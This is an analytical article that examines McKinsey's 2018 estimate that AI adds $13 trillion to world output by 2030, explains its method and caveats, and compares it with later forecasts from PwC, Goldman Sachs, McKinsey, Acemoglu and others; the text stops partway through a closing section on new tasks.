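# Jacques Bughin's $13 trillion AI forecast compared with later estimates and evidence

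## What did the 2018 McKinsey paper predict, and how did it reach $13 trillion?

In September 2018 the McKinsey Global Institute, the economics research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, published one of the earlier estimates of what artificial intelligence will add to the world economy. In its simulation, AI raises world output by about $13 trillion by 2030. Jacques Bughin, the first of the paper's five authors, was then a senior partner at McKinsey and a director of the institute. He has since left the firm to run an advisory company. His co-authors were Jeongmin Seong, a senior fellow at the institute; James Manyika, who chaired it; Michael Chui, one of its partners; and Raoul Joshi, a McKinsey consultant.

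The McKinsey Global Institute's *Notes from the AI frontier* predicted that AI would add $13 trillion to output by 2030, which it also expressed as a gain of 16 percent "compared with today" and as 1.2 percent of extra growth a year. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, published almost the same text that month as *Assessing the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

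Output means gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The $13 trillion is the extra annual output reached in 2030, not a total for the twelve years leading up to it, although the paper's phrase "cumulative GDP" can be read that way. The figure must be annual because growth of 1.2 percent a year compounds to 15 or 16 percent over twelve years, and 16 percent of the roughly $81 trillion the world produced at the time is $13 trillion.

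McKinsey measures the $13 trillion against a baseline of world output in 2018. Other forecasters use the output they expect in some future year without AI. That baseline is larger, so the same dollar gain is a smaller percentage of it. McKinsey is not quite consistent, since it also describes the 1.2 percent as additional growth. If the world economy would have grown by 3 percent a year anyway, another 1.2 percent a year would leave output in 2030 about $17 trillion higher, not $13 trillion.

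Percentage points measure the change in a rate, so growth that goes from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year rises by 0.7 percentage points. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it leaves out growth that comes only from buying more machines. *Miracle or Myth?*, a working paper from the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies, estimates that AI adds 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth and 0.4 to 0.9 to labour productivity growth. McKinsey's 1.2 is growth in total output rather than either kind of productivity, and it includes whatever firms gain by hiring more people and installing more equipment.

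### The seven channels

Bughin and colleagues built the total from seven channels through which AI could raise or lower output. They counted five kinds of technology as AI: computer vision, natural language, virtual assistants, robotic process automation (software that carries out routine office steps) and advanced machine learning. The table gives each channel's value for 2030, with eight entries because they split innovation into a gain and a loss to competition.

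| Channel | Effect by 2030, % of today's output | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | +3 | Extra staff and capital that firms take on to build and run AI |
| Substitution | +11 | Machines doing work that people did before |
| Innovation | +24 | New and better products, and new customers for old ones |
| Competition | −17 | Sales that innovating firms take from their rivals |
| Global data flows | +2 | Easier trade across borders and better use of foreign data |
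| Reinvestment | +3 | Higher wages and profits going back into the economy |
| **Gross effect** | **+26** | |
| Transition and implementation | −5 | Severance, new systems, hiring, training |
| Negative externalities | −4 | Lost spending and lost output during unemployment |
| **Net effect** | **+16** | The entries sum to 17 because of rounding |

Substitution is the channel in which a firm makes the same amount with fewer hours of human work. The 2018 paper estimates its size using a database from the institute's 2017 research on automation, which covers about 800 occupations and 2,000 work activities in 46 countries. In that earlier research, existing technology could in theory take over about half of all working time, and the middle scenario has machines replacing about 15 percent of hours worked worldwide by 2030. The 2018 simulation's figure is two or three percentage points higher,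 partly because it includes competition between firms to adopt AI.

The 11 percent, or $9 trillion, depends on the authors' stated assumption that displaced workers find work elsewhere, because producing the same output in fewer hours does not by itself make an economy bigger. Their average scenario has total employment flat or slightly lower in 2030. This is consistent with the assumption but isn't evidence for it, since both come from the same analysis.

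Innovation is the largest entry and the least certain. The institute had collected more than 400 cases in which companies could use AI. The authors used these to calculate the ratio between what AI saves through efficiency and what it brings in through new products and wider markets, then scaled the innovation estimate by that ratio, which gave 24 percent. They then subtracted 17 points, reasoning that much of what an innovating company earns comes out of other companies' sales. In their example, a passenger who switches from a taxi to an Uber adds to Uber's revenue but adds little or nothing to the total number of rides. That leaves 7 points, or about $6 trillion.

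Survey evidence supports a large deduction, though perhaps not one this large. In *Wait-and-See Could Be a Costly AI Strategy*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review three months before the paper, Bughin reported that early adopters attributed roughly half of their expected profit growth from AI to business taken from competitors. More than half of the firms that had not adopted AI expected early adopters to reduce their profits. The simulation removes about 70 percent of the innovation gain (17 points of 24). Had it removed half, innovation would have added 12 points instead of 7, and the headline gain would have been about 21 percent, or some $4 trillion more. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a ratio that is hard to observe, and the survey can't establish the right value because it measured profits, not output.

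The derivation is easiest to follow for global data flows, a small channel. Earlier work at the institute implied that data crossing borders could add about 7 percent to world GDP by 2030. Bughin and his coauthors attribute one-third of those flows to online trade between countries and credit AI with 30 to 40 percent of digital commerce. They then halve the result because they expect firms to have adopted only about half of AI's possible uses by 2030. That leaves AI with 5 to 10 percent of the value of the flows, or about 0.5 percent of GDP. The same calculation for the other two-thirds of the flows, with an AI share of 35 to 40 percent, gives about 1 percent. The total is 1.5 percent, shown as 2 in the table. The factors multiplied together are all rough estimates, some of them from other people's surveys.

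Augmentation and reinvestment add 3 points each. The augmentation estimate reflects an expected rise in AI spending from the 10 to 20 percent of digital budgets that companies reported in 2016 and 2017. The reinvestment gain is a spillover from workers spending their higher wages and firms reinvesting their profits. Each country's share of that gain depends on how much of the money stays in the country.

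The authors then subtract costs of about $7 trillion, whereas most earlier studies had tended to estimate only AI's gross potential. The transition itself, including severance pay, consultants' fees and retraining, accounts for five percentage points. The authors assumed that the average worker who needs retraining must relearn 2.5 tasks, and that support costs may last six months, where much of the literature counts one month. Another four points are negative externalities, which are harms to people other than the firm that causes them. Unemployed people produce nothing and spend less, and governments pay them benefits. The authors concede that these items may overlap and that a cost to one firm can be income to another. They also write that a fuller macroeconomic simulation would have to trace how the parts of the economy react to one another, whereas their own adds up the effects of each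 channel.

The positive entries in the table sum to 43 percent and the deductions to 26 percent, so the $13 trillion comes from subtracting one large, uncertain number from another.

### The surveys

Nearly every channel depends on how many companies use AI and how thoroughly they use it. To estimate this, the team used two surveys from 2017. One covered about 3,000 companies in 14 sectors, and the other polled 1,619 executives and senior managers online in June and July. From these the team estimated how likely a company was to adopt AI and how fully it would then absorb AI into its operations. Adopting meant investing in at least one of the five kinds of AI, even as a trial. In the simulation, about 70 percent of companies adopt AI by 2030.

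A team at the Free University of Brussels analysed both surveys independently and found similar patterns of adoption. That is a useful check on the statistics, but both teams used the same answers, so it doesn't address the problem with the sample. In a footnote to the same MIT Sloan Management Review article, Bughin described the 3,000 respondents as "AI-aware" executives. People who already follow a technology are more likely to work for companies that buy it.

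### When the gains arrive

In the simulation, the net effect by 2023 is only about 1 percent of output, and most of the 16 percent gain comes in the last years before 2030. The gains come late because adoption follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then leveling off, and because firms pay costs at the start. In Project Syndicate's *The promise and pitfalls of AI*, Bughin and the economist Nicolas van Zeebroeck put those costs at 80 percent of the gross gains after five years and one-third by 2030.

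These numbers help explain a claim in several versions of the work that AI may add at least three times as much to yearly growth around 2030 as in the first five years. If costs offset 80 percent of the gross gain in 2023 and leave a net gain of 1 percent, the gross gain is about 5 percent, or 1 point a year. Reaching 26 percent in 2030 then takes 3 points a year. Net of costs, the yearly gain rises much more sharply, from about 0.2 points to about 2.

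Bughin and his coauthors warned readers not to take a slow start as proof that AI's effect would be small. They cited the Solow paradox, in which years of heavy spending on computers did not show up in productivity statistics, and steam power, which took from James Watt's patent of 1769 until 1830 to match water power in Britain. These precedents are real, but a slow start also makes the simulation hard to test early, because a weak effect in 2023 would fit both its forecast and the view that AI will have little effect. They asked readers to look at the shape of the curve rather than the figure for any one year.

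The simulated gains also vary widely around the world average. Leading countries, mostly rich ones, gain 20 to 25 percent, while developing countries gain 5 to 15 percent. Part of the difference comes from wages, because firms have less reason to replace cheap labour. Companies that fully absorb AI within five to seven years could double their cash flow by 2030, while those that hold back could lose about 20 percent of theirs.

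### The caveats, and what happened to them

Bughin and colleagues wrote that their numbers "should not be read as forecasts". They offered the figures as a "directional perspective" and expected them to change as new data came in. The ITU edition weakened the disclaimer by changing "forecasts" to "exact forecasts".

The authors give a stronger warning about the surveys, whose respondents may lean towards early movers. Later adopters may behave differently, so the authors tell readers to treat the result as "the upper bound of estimates of AI's economic impact". Yet they also call it the result of their "average simulation". The two descriptions are compatible if the average is taken over many runs that all start from the same optimistic survey data. A reader who sees only the word "average" will still take $13 trillion for a middle estimate, as likely to be too low as too high.

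The bound isn't strict either. Bughin and his coauthors allow that nimble new companies could speed up adoption. They also leave out benefits that GDP does not record, such as time saved or better health.

Accounts of the $13 trillion forecast left out most of these caveats, starting with McKinsey's own public summary, which calls the analysis "a guide to the potential economic impact of AI" but omits the upper bound. The article by Bughin and van Zeebroeck also omits it, as does Harvard Business Review's *How competition is driving AI's rapid adoption*, which presents the two surveys as "high-quality data" without mentioning that they lean towards early movers.

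*AI could yield major boost to early adopters over competitors* (2018), a report on the trade site Consultancy.uk, went a little further than McKinsey. It opens by saying that as many as 70 percent of companies "will adopt" AI by 2030, where McKinsey had written "might". But it describes the extra growth as "up to" 1.2 percent, which is closer to the authors' warning than McKinsey's own summary is.

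Tubbesing (2018), in *AI technologies boost the economy*, written for the Hannover Messe trade fair's website, concluded that AI's effect is "much greater" than that of steam engines (0.3 percent a year), industrial robots (0.4) or information technology (0.6). The comparison comes from the McKinsey paper, which notes in a footnote that a direct comparison may not be possible because AI is a family of technologies. The historical figures also measure productivity, while the 1.2 percent for AI measures total output. The periods differ as well, since the steam figure is an average over the sixty years from 1850 to 1910. At 0.3 percent a year, growth over those sixty years compounds to about 20 percent, which is more than the simulated gain from AI by 2030.

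In November, Wladawsky-Berger (2018) discussed the McKinsey figure on a blog about innovation. A few weeks earlier, the same blog had a post on a larger figure, $15.7 trillion, from the accounting and consulting firm PwC.

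## How do the PwC, Goldman Sachs and later McKinsey figures compare with it?

PwC's $15.7 trillion is about a fifth larger than McKinsey's $13 trillion, but it is a smaller percentage gain, 14 percent against 16, because the baselines differ. McKinsey measures its gain against 2018 output of $81 trillion, while PwC uses the $114 trillion of output it expects in 2030 without new AI. Dividing $15.7 trillion by 14 percent gives about $112 trillion instead of $114 trillion only because of rounding. McKinsey's $13 trillion would be a gain of under 12 percent on PwC's baseline, and PwC's $15.7 trillion would be a gain of 19 percent on McKinsey's.

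### PwC's first estimate

PwC published its $15.7 trillion estimate in June 2017, more than a year before the McKinsey paper, and set out the method in *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018). PwC's economists used past data to estimate how AI affects labour productivity. For the consumer side, PwC and the German research organisation Fraunhofer scored products on how far AI could improve their quality, tailor them to the buyer or save the buyer time. The economists then fed both sets of estimates into a computable general equilibrium model, a simulation in which firms, households and governments around the world respond to one another through prices and trade. Bughin and his coauthors conceded that their simulation lacked this kind of interaction.

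Consumer demand accounts for $9.1 trillion of PwC's gain in 2030, or 58 percent. Productivity gains arrive sooner and make up 55 percent of the total effect from 2017 to 2030. PwC found product quality the hardest to quantify because little quantitative research existed, so it relied partly on its own experts. But when it cut the value of AI to consumers in this part of the model by 35 percent, the total fell only to $15.2 trillion.

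Timing makes more difference. If the world takes until 2040 to reach the adoption that PwC expected by 2030, the gain in 2030 is $11.2 trillion, or 9.8 percent. A later, steeper S-curve of adoption gives $14.2 trillion. PwC calls $11.2 trillion the minimum across its scenarios, but they all use the same estimate of how much AI affects the productivity of a firm that adopts it.

In PwC's baseline, the world economy grows from $75 trillion in 2016 to $114 trillion in 2030, or 3 percent a year. Adding $15.7 trillion from AI raises growth to 4 percent, an increase of about one percentage point a year. Adding McKinsey's $13 trillion to the same $114 trillion, but over twelve years, gives an increase of 0.9 points a year instead of McKinsey's 1.2.

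### Goldman Sachs counts from widespread adoption

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues. The paper covers only generative AI, which produces content such as text, images and code.

Goldman Sachs's economists started from a US database that lists the tasks in more than 900 occupations. They judged 13 of its 39 types of work activity open to automation, and assumed that AI could do tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, where working out the interest cost of financing a new building is a 4. On these assumptions, AI could automate a quarter of current work in the United States and 18 percent worldwide.

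They estimated growth by assuming that AI displaces about 7 percent of US workers, most of whom find slightly less productive jobs. They also assumed that workers whose jobs AI only partly automates become more productive, at a rate taken from earlier studies of firms that adopted AI. On these assumptions, AI adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth, roughly doubling its recent pace, and raises annual world output by 7 percent, or almost $7 trillion. The US gain ranges from 0.3 to 3.0 points across scenarios, and is lowest if AI can manage only level 2 tasks, such as skimming a short article for its main point.

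Both estimates cover a ten-year period that starts when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI, not in a specific year. The electric motor and the personal computer each took about 20 years to reach that level of adoption. The 7 percent therefore can't be compared directly with a figure for 2030. Spread over ten years, it is about 0.7 percentage points a year.

It is also lower than the productivity estimate would suggest. Hatzius and colleagues put the worldwide boost at 1.4 points a year, which compounds to about 15 percent over ten years. A later Goldman Sachs article gives 15 percent as the most AI could add to world output, and offers two reasons to expect less. The bank's forecasts already allow for some technological progress, so adding all of AI's effect would count part of it twice. Underlying productivity growth has also been slowing.

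In its March report, Goldman left AI out of its growth forecasts because the effect was too uncertain. In October 2023, it added 0.1 percentage points to its forecast of US growth in 2027 to account for AI, rising to 0.4 points in 2034 (Advisor Perspectives, 2023). If the addition rises evenly, AI makes US output about 0.7 percent higher in 2030 and 2 percent higher in 2034. In McKinsey's 2018 simulation, leading countries gained 20 to 25 percent by 2030. The October figures are the fairest of Goldman's to compare with McKinsey's, because the bank included them in its forecast and gave them dates.

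Goldman's position has changed little since. It still expects generative AI to raise labour productivity in rich countries by around 15 percent once firms have fully adopted it, according to Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year*. Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) forecasts that the larger boost will arrive in the early 2030s. Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (September 2026) puts AI's current net contribution to measured US growth at about 0.1 percentage points.

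### McKinsey's later figures

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, published in June 2023, gives several totals that were calculated without rerunning the 2018 simulation behind the $13 trillion forecast, so they are not updates of it. The best known is $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year, or roughly 2 to 4 percent of world output according to *Economic Forecast — GenAI Boom*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. McKinsey reached this total by listing 63 business uses of generative AI and estimating what each would be worth if companies across all industries adopted it. Counting time saved in other knowledge work raises the total to between $6.1 trillion and $7.9 trillion. Other kinds of AI could be worth a further $11 trillion to $17.7 trillion.

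These totals have no target year, and they combine lower costs with higher revenue. They add up the value of each use without subtracting sales that companies take from one another, for which the 2018 paper deducted 17 percentage points.

McKinsey's productivity estimate is easier to compare. It puts generative AI's contribution to labour productivity growth at 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year until 2040, which compounds to between 2 and 11 percent over 17 years. With all other automation technologies included, the range is 0.5 to 3.4 points a year. Both ranges depend on displaced workers moving to jobs at least as productive as their 2022 ones. The 2018 paper's substitution channel depends on much the same assumption.

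McKinsey has since published two more totals. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI agents and robots could bring gains of about $2.9 trillion a year by 2030 in the United States alone, nearly a tenth of its output. In October 2026, McKinsey estimated $2.52 trillion a year for the whole world. The later figure is lower partly because it is narrower. It covers selected tasks where AI is cost-effective, as EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026) reports, whereas the 2025 figure assumes that companies reorganise their work around AI.

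The 2026 analysis also accounts for the cost of running AI. According to ZDNet Korea (2026), handing AI an hour of a chief executive's work saves about $20, while handing it an hour of a waiter's work loses about $2. If the cost of running AI rises by 30 percent, the total drops by a third, to $1.67 trillion.

### PwC's second attempt

PwC addressed the subject again in an April 2025 press release, *AI adoption could boost global GDP by an additional 15 percentage points*. It projects a gain of 15 points by 2035 in the best of three scenarios, 8 points in a world with less trust and cooperation, and 1 point in the pessimistic scenario. PwC equates 15 points with about one extra point of growth a year, so the other two scenarios would add roughly 0.5 and 0.1 points a year.

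PwC reached this result by a different method from the one behind the 14 percent in 2017, though it looks like a confirmation of that figure. PwC's *Value in motion* documents the method, a simulation of companies that use AI responsibly, typically or recklessly. PwC graded the strength of each link by "T-shirt sizing", from extra small to extra large, with each size having twice the effect of the one below. It also drew on its own specialists to decide what share of companies would behave responsibly. Unlike the 2018 McKinsey paper, the simulation doesn't directly model competition between companies.

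PwC also used a different baseline. It took a standard projection of world growth and cut the growth rate by a fifth, reasoning that the projection already included some progress in AI. For growth of 3 percent a year, the rate in its 2017 baseline, that cut is 0.6 percentage points. In the best scenario AI adds one point to growth, so more than half of its contribution would only restore what PwC had removed. In the middle scenario AI would add slightly less than PwC had removed.

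### The estimates on one scale

The table shows each estimate in percentage points of growth a year where a period was given. The last row is from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise US TFP by 0.5 to 0.6 percent and US output by about 1 percent within ten years (*Markets have overestimated AI-driven productivity gains, says MIT economist*, 2024).

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Headline gain | Points a year |
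|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey 2018 | World output, five kinds of AI | 2018–2030 | 16% of 2018 output ($13tn) | 1.2, or 0.9 on PwC's baseline |
| PwC 2017 | World output, AI not yet in use in 2017 | 2017–2030 | Up to 14% of 2030 output ($15.7tn) | 1.0 |
| Hatzius and colleagues 2023 | World output, generative AI | Ten years from widespread adoption | 7% (almost $7tn) | 0.7 |
| Hatzius and colleagues 2023 | US labour productivity, generative AI | Ten years from widespread adoption | About 15% | 1.5 (range 0.3–3.0) |
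| Goldman Sachs forecast, October 2023 | US output | 2027–2034 | About 2% | 0.1 rising to 0.4 |
| McKinsey 2023 | World labour productivity, generative AI | 2023–2040 | 2–11% | 0.1–0.6 |
| McKinsey 2023 | Value of 63 business uses | None given | $2.6–4.4tn | Not convertible |
| PwC 2025 | World output, three scenarios | To 2035 | 15, 8 or 1 points | 1.0, 0.5 or 0.1 |
| EconoTimes on McKinsey 2026 | Value of AI in selected tasks | None given | $2.52tn | Not convertible |
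| Acemoglu 2024 | US output | Ten years | About 1% | 0.1 |

The converted figures are still not fully comparable, because growth in labour productivity equals growth in output only if hours worked stay the same, and the 2023 estimates leave out older kinds of AI. Even so, the two consulting-firm estimates from before ChatGPT are close to one percentage point a year. McKinsey's 2023 range for generative AI and the forecast Goldman adopted are both well below that.

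The highest estimates came from researchers, not consulting firms. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates. At the low end are Acemoglu's 0.07 percentage points a year on total factor productivity (TFP) and 0.15 points from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university research group. The highest are 18 points, from an academic paper by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30 points, from a model by the research group Epoch AI. In the two highest, AI eventually automates most or all work.

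### Criticism of the firms' forecasts

Acemoglu writes that the Goldman and McKinsey figures "may be far too optimistic", and describes consultants, journalists and technology experts telling executives that they will fall behind unless they invest massively in AI. But he overstates both figures. He presents Goldman's 7 percent as a prediction for "the next decade", but the bank's ten years start only once adoption is widespread. He also says McKinsey predicted 3 to 4 percentage points of extra growth a year, but its range was 0.5 to 3.4 for all automation technologies together, and its top figure for generative AI was 0.6.

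The firms have a commercial interest in AI. The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* notes that McKinsey published its 2026 findings on AI and productivity while aiming to have as many AI agents as human consultants, 40,000 of each, by the end of the year. PwC's press release about the 15 points also promotes its software for managing AI agents. Goldman Sachs sells investment banking rather than consulting, and its report discloses that analysts' pay depends partly on the bank's profits. The analysts also certify in it that the firm's business and client relationships have not influenced their views.

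A commercial interest in a number is a reason to check it, but doesn't show that it is too high. Goldman's economists built a much smaller effect into their forecast than their headline figure would have allowed. McKinsey conceded in that 2026 report that "sustained impact on performance is elusive". The concession does little harm to its business, since the suggested remedy is to redesign how companies work, which is the kind of advice McKinsey sells.

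Outsiders can check little of this work, which is harder to excuse. Goldman's report is the easiest to check because it uses a public database and states which activities and difficulty level it assumed, so another economist could rebuild much of the calculation. PwC has published long accounts of its methods, and its 2017 model uses a trade database that other researchers also use. But repeating the work would also require PwC's expert scores and, for 2025, its T-shirt sizes and its specialists' views on how companies will behave. McKinsey's 2018 estimate of innovation likewise relied on the firm's own collection of cases. Critics have found Acemoglu's estimate easier to test. Cunningham's survey includes a paper by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that put different inputs into the same formula and got about 0.68 points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's result.

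Another problem is that estimates of what AI could add turn into statements about what it will add. The firms' defence is that they never claimed to be predicting growth. PwC's *Economic impact of AI by 2030* describes the $15.7 trillion as the "net effect of AI, not growth prediction" and as the potential "size of the economic prize". Wars, financial crises or changes in trade policy could offset the gain. PwC adds that AI may only help economies maintain their usual growth as older technologies contribute less, because its baseline assumes that technology improves at its historical average rate. IANS's *AI could create $2.5 trillion in annual value globally* (2026) reports that McKinsey likewise describes its 2026 figures as a modelled scenario, not a prediction.

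PwC's defence describes the model accurately. But if the full $15.7 trillion could arrive without growth ever speeding up, growth statistics can't confirm or refute the estimate. The firms also invite the misreading. The headline of PwC's 2025 press release gives the 15 points without the "up to", and the two lower scenarios appear only further down.

McKinsey's $13 trillion and PwC's $15.7 trillion are similar totals, but their components differ too much for the two forecasts to corroborate each other. In McKinsey's simulation, replacing labour with machines adds $9 trillion, and new products add about $6 trillion after competition. PwC's split is nearly the reverse, with $6.6 trillion from productivity and $9.1 trillion from consumer demand.

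Later estimates also rely on earlier ones. Hatzius and colleagues supported their estimate of how much work AI could automate by comparing it with others, including a 2017 estimate by James Manyika, a co-author of the 2018 McKinsey paper, and his colleagues. PwC relied on a 2011 publication by Manyika and Charles Roxburgh when it cut baseline growth by a fifth in 2025. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, assumed that AI adds 1.5 points a year to productivity growth, a figure that Cunningham traces partly to Goldman Sachs. Cunningham's table lists their result, 2.5 points a year on output, in its own row.

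## Why is Daron Acemoglu's estimate so much smaller?

Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. The figure is small because he counts few tasks, assumes a modest saving on each and adds nothing for new products. He set out the calculation in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which *Economic Policy* published in 2025.

### Four numbers multiplied together

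Acemoglu's calculation uses a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In Acemoglu's version, the economy's gain equals the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. If AI made a tenth of all work 20 percent cheaper, the economy would gain 2 percent. The rule is accurate for small changes, but a very large saving would change how much people spend on each task, so the original shares would no longer apply.

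Acemoglu uses two studies to estimate the share of tasks that AI will affect over the next ten years. Eloundou and colleagues judged in 2023 which tasks a large language model could speed up considerably, and these make up about 20 percent of US tasks by value. Svanberg and colleagues studied computer vision and found that AI was worth its cost in 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applies that percentage to all the tasks Eloundou and colleagues identified, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks.

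For the saving, he averages the results of two experiments, one with customer service staff and one with professionals doing writing tasks, and gets 27 percent of labour costs. Labour is only part of what a task costs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online comparison from a research centre that Acemoglu co-directs, gives labour's share as 53.5 percent. The full sum is:

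0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent over ten years

Acemoglu then lowers this to 0.53 percent. The early experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn because success is clear, such as answering a customer's question. Other work depends heavily on context and has no objective measure of success to learn from, so he expects AI to save less there. He expects GDP to rise more than TFP, by roughly 1 to 1.6 percent, because firms also invest in more equipment.

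The share of tasks limits the result more than the size of the saving does. If AI did the 4.6 percent of tasks without any labour, the same formula would give a gain of only 2.5 percent. If it did all of the exposed 20 percent without labour, the gain would be about 11 percent. Anyone who expects much more has to argue that AI can do a larger part of the economy's work, or that it will do something other than make existing work cheaper.

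### Where the 2018 paper differs

The part of the 2018 McKinsey paper closest to Acemoglu's estimate is its substitution channel, in which machines do work that people did before. That channel adds 11 percent to output, about 17 times Acemoglu's 0.66 percent. The share of work involved accounts for roughly a factor of four, since machines replace 17 or 18 percent of hours in McKinsey's simulation, while AI affects 4.6 percent of tasks in Acemoglu's estimate. The gain on each piece of work accounts for another factor of four. McKinsey gets about 0.6 percent of output from each percent of hours replaced, while Acemoglu gets 0.14 percent from each percent of tasks affected.

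The gain per task differs because the two calculations are based on different uses of AI. In McKinsey's, a machine takes over the work and the displaced worker goes on to produce something else. Acemoglu's 27 percent comes from experiments in which people used AI as an aid and still did much of the work themselves.

New products account for another large part of the gap. They add 7 percentage points in the 2018 paper, after subtracting the effects of competition, and nothing in Acemoglu's estimate. Their true contribution is almost certainly above zero, but McKinsey's figure is too uncertain to establish its size.

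The remaining differences are smaller or harder to measure. McKinsey counted five kinds of AI, whereas Acemoglu's exposure figure covers language models. McKinsey also subtracted nine points for transition costs and unemployment, which Acemoglu's formula leaves out, so the gap between the two estimates is even larger before those deductions. Acemoglu's estimate is also for the United States, so his 1 to 1.6 percent of GDP should be compared with the 20 to 25 percent that leading countries gain in the 2018 simulation, which widens the gap further.

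### Different evidence in the same formula

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, kept Acemoglu's formula but changed three of its four numbers. They got 0.68 percentage points a year by assuming that 60 percent of tasks are exposed to AI, that using AI is profitable for half of those, and that it cuts costs by 40 percent. They call this a median, but they calculated it from one chosen set of inputs. The lowest values they found in the literature give 0.07 points a year, and the highest give 1.24.

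Their strongest argument is about profitability. The 23 percent figure reflects what computer vision cost at the time of the study, so using it in a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI will not get cheaper. If costs fall by 22 percent a year, one estimate of the recent trend in computing, AI becomes profitable for about half of exposed tasks within ten years. If they fall by 50 percent a year, it becomes profitable for about 80 percent.

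Aghion and Bunel also reasonably question Acemoglu's 27 percent saving, which averages a 14 percent gain from the customer service study and a 40 percent gain from the writing experiment. By their account, the productivity gain in the customer service study was 14 percent in the first month and settled at around 25 percent after three months. They use the later figure and add a third experiment, in which programmers gained 56 percent. Acemoglu had left that experiment out because it tested too narrow a task.

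The 60 percent figure is harder to defend, and it matters most because using it instead of Acemoglu's 20 percent triples the result. The study behind it rated human abilities rather than tasks and doesn't report what share of GDP the exposed tasks make up. Aghion and Bunel assume that this share is also close to 60 percent. With Acemoglu's 20 percent and their other numbers, the gain is about 0.23 percentage points a year.

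They also estimated AI's effect by comparing it with earlier technologies instead of analyzing tasks. AI would add 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matched the effect of electricity in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 if it matched that of computers in the United States around 2000. Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, reaches a similar figure from trends in investment in software, research and other intangible assets. According to MS2Discovery's *AI as an Innovation*, he expects up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

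These figures are based on earlier technologies, so they are reliable only if AI is comparable to them. Frey (2026) rejects that comparison in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, arguing that AI automates something fundamentally different from what personal computers and the internet did. He says we would be fortunate if AI matched even their short-lived boom.

The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual TFP growth, which falls between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's. It starts from the same kind of evidence on tasks, then adds likely adoption rates and a model of how industries buy from one another. This is the most complete of the task-based estimates from 2024, and even its low end is almost four times Acemoglu's.

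Newer models give larger gains. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do work tasks, some alone and some with one of 13 language models. Base pay was fixed per task, so base pay per minute measures speed, and it was 81 percent higher for those with AI. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by a further 8 percent. Merali extended that trend five years ahead and got a productivity gain of 175 percent. Putting that figure into Acemoglu's formula gave a gain of about 20 percent over ten years.

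Two choices account for much of this. Merali drops the 23 percent step, arguing that running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wages. He also enters the 175 percent productivity gain where the formula calls for a cost saving, which can't exceed 100 percent. A worker who is 175 percent more productive needs 64 percent less time. With a 64 percent saving, the gain is about 7 percent, or 3.6 percent if only half of the exposed tasks are profitable. The lower figure is about 0.36 points a year, inside the OECD's range.

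*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, gives three scenarios to 2030 rather than a single estimate. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP growth reaches 15 percent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The researchers also surveyed US adults, whose median answers fitted the middle scenario, with GDP 8 percent higher by 2030.

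The table compares the inputs. Korinek and colleagues define theirs slightly differently, and their full model does more than multiply four numbers.

| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Merali | Korinek and colleagues: modest / substantial / extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 20% | 60% | 20% | 20 / 30 / 50% |
| Share of those where firms use AI | 23% | 50% | All | 20 / 40 / 60% |
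| Saving or productivity gain per task | 27% | 40% | 175% | 35 / 57 / 123% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 57% | 60% |
| Total gain | 0.66% in ten years | 6.8% in ten years | 19.9% in ten years | 0.7 / 3.1 / 13.4% in six years |
| Points a year | 0.07 | 0.68 | 1.8 | 0.12 / 0.51 / 2.10 |

Anthropic has also made an estimate from records of how people use its model Claude. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing this estimate with Acemoglu's, puts it at 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, based on the same framework as his. The records have the advantage of showing real work instead of experiments. But people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, and Anthropic has a financial interest in the result because it sells Claude.

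### New tasks and faster research

Another objection is that the formula covers only work that people already do, which changing the inputs would not address. The critical essay *Contra Acemoglu on AI* points out that Acemoglu's paper describes four ways AI could raise productivity. His estimate covers two of them, automating tasks and helping workers do them. It leaves out improving machines for tasks that are already automated and creating new tasks.

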